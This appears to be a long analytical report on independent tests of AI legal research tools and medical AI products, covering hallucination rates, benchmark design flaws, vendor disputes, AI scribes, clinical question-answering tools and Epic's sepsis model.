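A tester can also automate part of a legal test by looking up each citation in a database and counting the missing ones as hallucinations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the database. Ovcharov, who works for the legal AI company LEX AI, asked four commercial models 100 questions about Ukrainian law and looked up the statute articles they cited in a database of articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. When the database held about 467,000 citation records, the models appeared to hallucinate between 15% and 21% of their citations. Ten weeks later it had grown to about 331 million records, and the rate for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%.

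The higher figures were almost entirely wrong. For a fifth system, Ovcharov looked up all 54 articles that the small database had flagged, and every one existed. The large database flagged four articles from the whole test. Two were invented, including Article 393 of a code that ends at Article 193. One was real, but no court decision in the database had cited it. Ovcharov could not determine whether the legislature had repealed the fourth. An earlier version of the paper reported the higher figures as real hallucination rates. They seemed believable partly because they were close to the Stanford results, although those came from a different country and method.

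The error can also go the other way, because the large database contained some article numbers that do not exist, so an invented citation could pass. The fifth system searched the same body of court decisions that the database came from and scored 100% against the large version. A vendor that checks its product's citations against the collection the product searches will get a nearly perfect score almost automatically. Ovcharov recommends publishing the database's size and date with every score, which seems like the least a vendor should do.

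Even a perfect database can show only that a source exists. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that a legal claim needs a "warrant": the cited authority must exist, apply in the relevant jurisdiction, be current, have the legal status that the answer gives it, and support the claim. In their main example, a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A tool might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, a real and relevant rule that does set a 30-day limit. The citation would pass checks for existence and relevance, but the answer would be wrong because the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

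Partial support is easy to miss in ordinary documents too. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a summary that valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The cited testimony mentioned the amount but not life insurance.

Magesh and colleagues' category of misgrounded answers already covers much of this. Taranukhin and Shwartz add more detailed labels, such as "partial support", "out of scope" and "unsettled", and grade how a tool handles missing information. In the appeal example, a flat refusal fails because the tool could have explained both deadlines. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried the labels on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their trial shows that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones, but it did not measure how often real products fail. They estimate that a first test with 250 questions would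 take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, which is expensive for a university but affordable for a company that sells legal research.

### How tests go wrong

Easy questions produce impressive scores. Ovcharov also trained a model to distinguish genuine citations from corrupted ones, and it was right 99.7% of the time. In about a quarter of the pairs, the corrupted citation had an article number between 9000 and 9999, which no Ukrainian code reaches. The model could identify these from the length of the number alone.

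An error rate can mislead whether or not refusals are included in the total. Suppose a product refuses 60 of 100 questions, answers 23 correctly and gets 17 wrong. Its error rate is 17% of all questions but 42.5% of the questions it answered. A product can lower the first figure by refusing more questions, and the second figure doesn't show how few questions it answered correctly. A buyer therefore needs the number of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. In the Stanford tests, one tool gave no answer, or no sources, for more than 60% of questions.

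A model may also have seen the test questions in training, because developers train on large amounts of public text. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the US standards agency began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. It is harder to keep questions secret when testing a commercial legal tool, because the tester has to send them to the vendor's system. The vendor could then correct those answers without fixing the underlying problem, so each new test needs new questions.

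A model that grades its own answers is likely to repeat its mistakes, so Magesh and colleagues graded everything by hand. A grader built on another company's model may make different mistakes, but the tester still has to compare its marks with those of human experts.

Finally, the product and the reference data may change. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, changed even during their study. A routine update overwrote Ovcharov's small database, so nobody can now repeat that half of the test. A published result therefore needs the date and version of the model, the search system and the database.

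### A model accuracy statement

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft guidance on running and reporting tests, but following it is voluntary. Nothing prevents a vendor from publishing a proper statement now. Here is one for an invented product, with invented figures:

> ExampleLaw Research 4.2 answered 920 of 1,000 test questions and declined the other 80. Of the 920 answers, 92 were wrong, or 10.0% (95% interval 8.2% to 12.1%). An answer counts as wrong if it misstates the law on a point that could change what a lawyer does, or omits an exception that would change the result. It also counts as wrong if it cites a source that does not exist, does not apply, is no longer good law or does not support the statement. Four of the wrong answers cited a nonexistent source. The average answer contained 14 consequential statements, and 0.9% of these were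 wrong. An outside firm, paid by ExampleLaw, drew the questions at random from those that consenting US law firms had asked in August 2026. ExampleLaw's engineers did not see the selection before the test. Two lawyers graded every answer without seeing the product's name or each other's marks, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 94% of answers (kappa 0.67). The graders found 44 of 50 planted errors, so the true error rate is probably nearer 11%. The test ran from September 1 to 12, 2026, on the legal database as it stood on September 1. It did not cover tax, immigration or foreign law. ExampleLaw will withdraw this statement when it changes the model or the search system, and will use new questions for the next test. Customers may inspect the questions, answers and grades under a confidentiality agreement.

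A law firm could check this by collecting 100 answers from version 4.2 to its own recent questions and having a lawyer grade them under the same definition. About 10 wrong answers would be consistent with the statement. Even if the true rate were 12.1%, the top of the interval, the firm would find 20 or more wrong answers only about 2% of the time. A firm that found that many should ask to see the graded answers, since either the statement is wrong or the firm's questions are harder than the average customer's.

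## What independent tests of legal research tools found

Much of the public evidence about legal research assistants comes from two tests. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested three products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found far more errors than the advertising suggested. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three products from smaller vendors, and all four scored higher than a group of lawyers. These results are compatible because the products, questions and scoring differed. Neither test covers the assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell now.

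### The Stanford tests of 2024

Magesh and colleagues put the same 202 questions to every product, in four groups:

- 80 general research questions, such as when a state court has decided a prisoner's federal claim "on the merits" if it never mentioned federal law.
- 70 questions tied to a place or time, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
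- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels.
- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a named case.

The researchers took forty questions word for word from bar exam practice material and an existing benchmark, and wrote or adapted the rest. They registered all the questions in advance and, with one exception, had not tried any on the products before then. They later reworded a few to draw out a factual answer, and report that leaving these out barely changes the hallucination rates.

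The researchers pasted the questions by hand into Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and into Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research between May 23 and 27. They also graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as accurate if it was correct and properly sourced, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no sources.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
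|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Other versions of these figures differ by about one percentage point, which is about two answers on 202 questions. For example, Stanford HAI gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as more than 34%.

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave far fewer complete answers. Excluding incomplete answers, about 45% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

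The researchers also asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, the same questions without giving it any documents to search. It hallucinated on 43% of them, more than any of the three legal products. But this comparison probably overstates the legal products' advantage, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing. Even so, Westlaw's rate was only ten percentage points lower, although its assistant could search one of the largest legal databases in the world and appears to have run on GPT-4 itself.

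Westlaw also gave the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for errors. If errors were spread evenly through the text, cutting Westlaw's answers to 219 words would lower its error rate from 33% to about 22%. Length might therefore explain around two-thirds of the gap between the two products, though a lawyer still has to check the whole answer.

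### Why the answers were wrong

The products listed the documents they had retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each wrong answer with its sources and infer what had gone wrong. They could not see which passages had reached the language model, so the causes they identified are informed judgments. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers to which each cause contributed. Some answers had more than one cause.

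| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best source | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply or was no longer good law | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model accepted the user's false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw had about twice as many hallucinations as Lexis+ AI, so these shares represent different numbers of answers. Poor search contributed to about 13 wrong answers from Westlaw and 16 from Lexis+ AI, while bad reasoning contributed to about 41 from Westlaw and only 10 from Lexis+ AI. Most of Westlaw's extra errors therefore came from what the model did with the documents, and a better database would not have prevented them. Both companies' marketing had emphasised the quality of their databases.

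Several of these wrong answers stated the opposite of the law. Westlaw's assistant wrote that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the money it lent. The Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's supreme court had struck it down.

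The researchers also noticed that Westlaw's assistant often stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the system wrote its text first, then added citations and left out any case with a red flag, Westlaw's warning that a decision is no longer good law on some point. If so, a feature meant to keep bad citations out of the answer left the overruled rule in place without the citation that would have alerted readers to the problem.

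### The dispute over the Stanford tests

The first version of the paper, published in May 2024, did not cover Westlaw's assistant. The only Thomson Reuters product it tested was Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of how-to guides, templates and checklists, and it reported that 18% of that product's answers were accurate. The legal technology site LawNext called this a comparison of apples and oranges. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, asked Westlaw's assistant why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, a question that Ask Practical Law AI had failed. Westlaw's assistant correctly replied that she had not.

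Emily Colbert, who ran the product, wrote for Thomson Reuters that the company had not built it for research into cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions its guides did not cover. This is a good explanation for the 62% of answers that were incomplete, but not for the 17% that were wrong, since by her account the product should have declined those questions too. Magesh and colleagues point out that Thomson Reuters advertised the Practical Law database as helping lawyers in all major practice areas "deliver accurate answers quickly and confidently".

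Thomson Reuters had refused all three of the researchers' requests for access to Westlaw's assistant. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext that the refusals illustrated "a core point of the study", the industry's lack of transparency. A law librarian's critique, *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024), replies that Thomson Reuters had not singled out Stanford, because it had not given the product to any academic institution. It also complains that the paper did not mention the access problem until page nine, and suggests that the team published early to put pressure on the company. The complaint about page nine is fair, because readers needed to know at once that the paper had not tested the main Westlaw product. Thomson Reuters later provided access, in the days before publication according to Colbert, but after it according to the researchers.

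LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that, in the second round of testing, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw assistant gave fewer accurate answers than Lexis+ AI and hallucinated at nearly twice the rate.

Critics also objected to the test questions. *Reflections* says that they often included false statements and so were designed to expose weaknesses. But only 22 of the 202 questions had a false premise, and the products were most accurate on these, so removing them would probably have made the products look worse. Dahn's objection, that customers rarely ask some of these kinds of question, is stronger. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compares Thomson Reuters' own figure of about 90% accuracy with Stanford's 42%. This overstates the disagreement, because a quarter of Westlaw's answers in the Stanford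 test were incomplete rather than wrong. A better comparison is about 10% wrong with 33% wrong, a gap that harder questions could explain.

*Reflections* also objects that one mistake among five points made the whole answer count as wrong. This is true, so an answer graded as hallucinated could still have been mostly useful. But the grading was lenient in other ways. An answer that covered only part of the question could count as correct, and so could a refusal on a false-premise question if it mentioned that the product had found no relevant sources.

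LexisNexis objected that the researchers had defined hallucination too broadly and had tested an old version of its tool. Magesh and colleagues accept that the version was old. Pfeifer told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate, but he did not give a figure.

LexisNexis still advertised the results. In the headline of *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), a post dated June 1, it announced that its product gave accurate answers at "more than three times" the rate of a Thomson Reuters product (Ask Practical Law AI). The rate was about one and a half times that of Westlaw's assistant, whose results the researchers had published two days earlier. LexisNexis acknowledged in the post that the comparison was not truly head-to-head. It also said that a new release had fixed many of the problems, so the score it advertised belonged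 to a version it had already replaced.

People still quote the old results as if they were current. *Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026), a news article from November, attributes the rates of 17%, 33% and 43% to "a 2025 Stanford RegLab study". The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the answers it evaluated dated from spring 2024.

### The Vals study of 2025

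Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialist products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms, including Paul Weiss and Reed Smith, supplied 200 questions like those they meet in practice, along with model answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because it was worded incorrectly. It collected the products' answers in the first three weeks of July 2025, and ChatGPT could search the web.

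Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked every score of zero. Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialist products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but averaged six points higher than it on sources. Counsel Stack came first, but a spread of four points on about 200 questions is probably too small to rank the products.

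Vals AI's accuracy scores measure the percentage of available points a product earned, not the percentage of its answers that were correct. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion despite minor errors or omissions got two. A product could score 80% by answering 80% of the questions perfectly and getting the rest completely wrong, or by answering 40% perfectly and making minor mistakes in the other 60%. In the second case, as many as 60% of the answers could count as hallucinated under the Stanford rules. Vals AI's scores therefore cannot show that hallucination rates have fallen since 2024.

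The lawyers' lower score also needs careful interpretation. The lawyers came from a single firm, had two weeks to answer and could not ask follow-up questions. Their answers were shorter, and they lost points for this because the graders compared every answer with a model answer. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers scored 18% and the AI products between 80% and 100%, because the lawyers had given the basic rule without properly explaining the exceptions. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that the lawyers would have done much better with stronger incentives and a supervising partner to return weak answers.

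Lawyers did better than the AI products when a question depended on context. One question asked about remedies under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some lost marks because they treated it as a real estate question. The AI products outscored the lawyers on 75% of the questions overall, but the lawyers scored higher in four of the ten question types.

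Scores were also 14 points lower on average for questions covering more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not fall. Only one question required a survey of all 50 states, and all participants struggled with it. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi relied on an incomplete secondary source. Vendors advertise such surveys heavily; according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Westlaw promises "comprehensive reports" with "current and thorough findings", and LexisNexis says that its tool does in minutes what used to take weeks. One question is not enough to judge these products, and Vals AI did not use the special workflows that vendors build for such surveys.

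The test was artificial in other ways. Vals AI made the task easier by telling the products which jurisdiction's law to search, but harder by allowing no follow-up questions. It did not ask for research to go into a court filing, where false citations have caused the most trouble. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

### Who controls the evidence

A vendor can keep outsiders from measuring its error rate by restricting access, even if it doesn't forbid testing. LexisNexis's terms of service, for example, bar researchers from using a program to submit questions. Magesh and colleagues cite restricted access and the work of grading as reasons they tested only 202 questions. A person can paste in a few hundred questions by hand, which is enough to check a claim of 90% accuracy. Checking a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 takes 300,000 questions,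 which is too many to paste by hand, so only the vendor or a tester with its permission can check claims that ambitious.

Vals AI gets access to products by testing only those whose makers agree, but the makers can withdraw before publication. In its first report, from February 2025, Vals AI tested products from Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow on seven tasks, such as summarising documents. LexisNexis had also signed up but withdrew. It told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate".

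Vals AI moved legal research into a separate study. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the market leaders Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. Artificial Lawyer also reports, without naming the company, that at least one "big player" took part and then did not want its results shown.

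Vendors can reasonably complain that Vals AI published its results three months after collecting the answers, because the products may have changed by then. But the smaller vendors faced the same delay and stayed in the test. Artificial Lawyer has a more convincing explanation for the withdrawals, which is that a market leader has more to lose from coming second, even by one percentage point. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be higher than the average for all the products tested. A buyer should ask whether a vendor has ever withdrawn from an independent test and, if so, to see the results.

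In June 2024, Dahn wrote for Thomson Reuters that there was "a clear need for third-party evaluation" and proposed a consortium to develop benchmarks. Sixteen months later, the company was absent from the Vals study of legal research. It has instead published Ju's *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, which compares the company's CoCounsel Legal with Clio, Lexis+ with Protégé and general models. Thomson Reuters has an obvious interest in the outcome, though it calls the analysis "objective".

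Magesh and colleagues think that professional bodies or other third parties with no stake in the results should test legal research tools. They cite facial recognition, where the US standards agency NIST has long tested vendors' products. This seems right, and law firms are in a good position to insist on it because they could refuse to buy from any vendor that does not submit to a test and allow the results to be published, whatever they are.

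### Measurements from 2026

*From Process to Evidence*, a review from July 2026, notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the products change quickly, and that each study tests particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. The few studies it surveys measure such different things that they cannot show a trend.

Das and colleagues provide more recent figures, but for eight systems that researchers assembled from standard search methods and language models, not for commercial products. On 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code, 8.3% to 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement, depending on the system. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate, and a small open model had the highest.

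The search method greatly affected how often even a strong model made unsupported statements. On the civil code, GPT-5 made them in 8.3% of its answers with keyword search and 22.0% with embedding search. On data protection law with embedding search, GPT-5 had a higher rate than the older GPT-4 (36.2% compared with 20.1%), although it contradicted the evidence less often. A vendor's switch to the latest model therefore does not show that its product makes fewer errors.

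The 8.3% figure is probably too low. The rate for contradictions alone was 16.6% for the same system on the same questions, and it should never be the higher of the two, since a contradicted statement is also an unsupported one. The two rates seem to come from different checking methods, which evidently give different results for many of the answers.

Lawyers also wrote 142 new questions for the study, and the results were broadly similar. Questions with a false premise produced high hallucination rates in this set, although Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant had handled them well in 2024. A buyer should include such questions when testing a tool, because clients often come to a lawyer with a mistaken idea of the law.

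Evidence about commercial products in everyday use is mostly anecdotal. In the interview study *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis "often cite to cases that do not stand for the principles" given. The Stanford researchers found the same kind of error, but one lawyer's impression cannot show how common it is.

### Which advertised claims survive

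In the Stanford tests, Westlaw's assistant repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases, which contradicts Thomson Reuters' promise of checks that "ensure our answers are grounded in good law".

The Stanford results contradict LexisNexis's claim of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" if it is read broadly, but not if it means only that the linked cases exist. Magesh and colleagues mention some evidence against the narrower claim, a 2024 social media post that reported Lexis+ AI citing cases decided in 2025, but they do not say whether those citations had links.

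Dahn's statement that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero" is harder to judge. LawNext printed the full quotation, in which Dahn went on to explain that invented cases and statutes were now uncommon. The Stanford researchers found that Westlaw's assistant had invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules, but they did not report a separate rate for inventions. They therefore refuted the broad claim about hallucinations but did not settle whether invented authorities are uncommon.

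The researchers also did not test Casetext's claim that CoCounsel "does not make up facts", because they did not examine that product. Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer (*Thomson Reuters*, 2024) that Westlaw's assistant "leverages innovation in Casetext". That makes the claim look doubtful, but products that share technology can have different error rates.

Specialist tools were more reliable than general chatbots in 2024, when the chatbot could not look anything up. By July 2025, ChatGPT had web search and matched the specialist products on accuracy, so their remaining advantage was in sources. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters was still advertising "95%+" accuracy for professional tools against 60–70% for public ones. The Vals scores make a gap of 25 points or more hard to believe, but they cannot disprove the 95% figure, because they are not percentages of correct answers and the test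 included no Thomson Reuters product.

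## What independent tests of medical AI products found

Independent tests of AI scribes, question-answering tools and illness prediction models have all found errors that could harm patients. In one large test of question-answering tools, about three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, which hallucination rates do not include. Outside hospitals found the first version of Epic's sepsis model much weaker than advertised, but four health systems later confirmed the figures Epic reported for the second version.

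### AI scribes

Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* reports that the company's technology was "catching 97% of the confabulations" on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Its subtitle, "Toward Hallucination-Free AI-Generated Clinical Notes", describes an aim. A detector checks each claim in a draft note against the transcript, and a second system then corrects the flagged claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag.

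Abridge's detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in a test set, some of which Abridge created by altering realistic claims. This figure does not show how many finished notes contain an error, because that also depends on how many errors the first drafts contain. If 100 drafts had 50 unsupported claims, a 97% catch rate would leave 1.5 undetected. Abridge does not report how many unsupported claims its own drafts contain, or how often the detector flags true statements, which matters because deleting a true statement creates an omission. A detector that checks only the note's contents also cannot detect omissions.

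Abridge relies on doctors to catch the errors its guardrails miss. It says that the guardrails and clinician review together ensure "factual accuracy for Abridge notes entered into the EHR" (electronic health record). That strong promise assumes that busy clinicians read the notes carefully.

The main outside tests of AI scribes do not name the products, partly because vendors' contracts restrict it. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and several clinicians wrote notes from five simulated visits, and raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. The scribes' notes scored lower than the clinicians' in all ten domains, including accuracy and thoroughness. The study does not show which scribe did worst, and The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that "contractual limitations" kept them from interpreting results for specific vendors.

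*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations, mostly in August 2026. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems. Language models listed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each important error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one important error passed this check in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician author upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12.

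After telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded physical examinations that could not have taken place. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, one scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and other details. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%.

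The rate also depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues had one model review the possible errors in 115 of the notes twice. It found errors in 27.8% of notes when told to reject any finding it could defensibly refute, and in 96.5% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The strict figure is probably too low, because the two clinicians also saw 13 errors that the strict review had rejected and judged them all genuine.

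Buyers do not always give accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the province's purchasing agency tested every bidder's AI scribe on the same two simulated recordings. Among the 20 vendors it approved, 9 had scribes that invented information, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one recording. A vendor could win approval even with a zero for accuracy, which was worth 4% of the total score. Presence in Ontario was worth 30%.

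These results come from only two recordings per product, so they show what kinds of mistake the scribes made but not how often they make them. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the audit covered scribes from 2024 and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. The first objection is fair, but Fox and colleagues found that 2026 products also recorded wrong drugs and made-up findings.

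### How a "severe" category shrinks the rate

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians graded 356 of their own AI-drafted notes from the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. An omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. A hallucination was inaccurate information that nobody had discussed and the AI had made up. The two kinds of error need to be counted separately because a doctor who reads a draft can see an invented examination but can notice a missing symptom only by remembering it.

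They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. A vendor could truthfully take any of these rates from the same notes:

| What counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any quality concern | 114 of 356 notes | 32% |
| Any hallucination | 41 of 356 notes | 11.5% |
| A hallucination rated 4 or 5 | 9 of 356 notes | 2.5% |
| A hallucination rated 5 | 3 of 356 notes | 0.8% |
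| A hallucination rated 5, per statement | 3 of about 14,240 statements | 0.02% |

The last row assumes 40 statements per note and one such hallucination in each of the three notes. If the doctors had corrected all three and the vendor counted only errors that remained after their review, its rate would be zero. Pieces Technologies, which later settled with Texas, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A buyer who sees such a figure should ask for the rate of all errors, including omissions, in the notes before doctors correct them.

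Which errors count as "severe" is also a matter of judgment. The Davis physicians gave only a 3 to a note that wrongly said a patient was on methadone, so a vendor that counted only errors rated 4 or higher would leave it out. The physicians rated about 16% of errors 4 or 5, while Fox and colleagues graded 77% of the errors in their study as critical. Much of that difference probably arose because Fox and colleagues discarded minor errors before grading.

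Abridge publishes definitions for its three grades of unsupported claims. A claim is "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. The definition is reasonable, but Abridge does not report how often any of the grades occurs.

### Tools that answer clinicians' questions

OpenEvidence is a free search tool that answers doctors' questions from medical journals. In a statement reproduced by Human Progress, the company called its system "the first AI in history to score a perfect 100%" on the US medical licensing exam. That claim concerns exam questions with known answers. The score also may not belong to the product doctors use, because the company announced it alongside a new model that explains those answers to students, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches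 free explanation model*.

OpenEvidence did less well in an outside test. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, compared it and a competitor, UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. *Nature Medicine* later published a version that used newer general models. In that version, OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of exam-style questions correctly and Google's Gemini 97.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On open-ended clinical scenarios, OpenEvidence scored 62.6% and OpenAI's GPT 88.0%. The scenarios came from HealthBench, which OpenAI created, so they may have favoured its model. HealthBench awards points for meeting doctors' criteria, so 62.6% is not the share of answers that were right.

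OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" failings, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one of the journal's reviewers had written of "fundamental flaws" in the paper's first version.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reached the opposite result. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without the products' names. The physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5's more accurate in 14.7%, and the two about equal in the rest. OpenEvidence also beat the Claude and Gemini models.

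OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although the researchers agreed the plan with it and have no affiliation with the company. Only 1.2% of the physicians it emailed completed the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The median time for a comparison was about two minutes, which left little time to check sources. More fundamentally, a preference does not show that either answer was right, so the study does not measure the error rate. It is decent evidence that doctors like OpenEvidence's answers to the questions they ask it.

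*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a benchmark that measures how dangerous a tool's medical advice could be. Physicians created 1,000 variants of 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians judged whether possible actions, such as ordering a test, would help or harm the patient, so a tool can fail by leaving out a necessary action as well as by recommending a harmful one. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools that retrieve documents. Their advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

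A July 2026 round of testing covered OpenEvidence and Doximity's assistant, Ask, by name. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that Ask ranked first and that omissions made up 76.6% of harmful errors across all the systems. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score, arguing that a rigorous study would not let an AI with a perfect memory ask for a re-test. His objection is a good one if Doximity did get a second attempt at the same cases, but it does not affect the finding about omissions.

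OpenEvidence's citations seem to be real. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 references it gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not test whether the references supported the answers, so the result resembles the narrow reading of LexisNexis's claim about linked citations.

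In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side*, other researchers asked the tool how urgently patients in written scenarios needed care. It was right in 71.3% of its 449 answers to clear-cut cases. In 12.5%, it recommended care that was not urgent enough, which leaves about 16% in which it recommended more urgent care than necessary. The first mistake could kill a patient, while the second usually wastes time and money.

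### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

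University of Michigan researchers tested a sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of only 0.63, as reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays. AUCs in outside validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

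Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest some reasons for the gap. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. The developers had also compared its predictions with labels that were not based on a clinical definition of sepsis.

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained it on a clinical definition and let each hospital tune it to its own patients. Epic reported values of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters, setting the threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

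| Site | Area under the curve | Patients with sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

These results broadly confirm Epic's figures, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. But even at MetroHealth, where the area under the curve was highest, four out of five flagged patients did not have sepsis, because so few patients there developed it.

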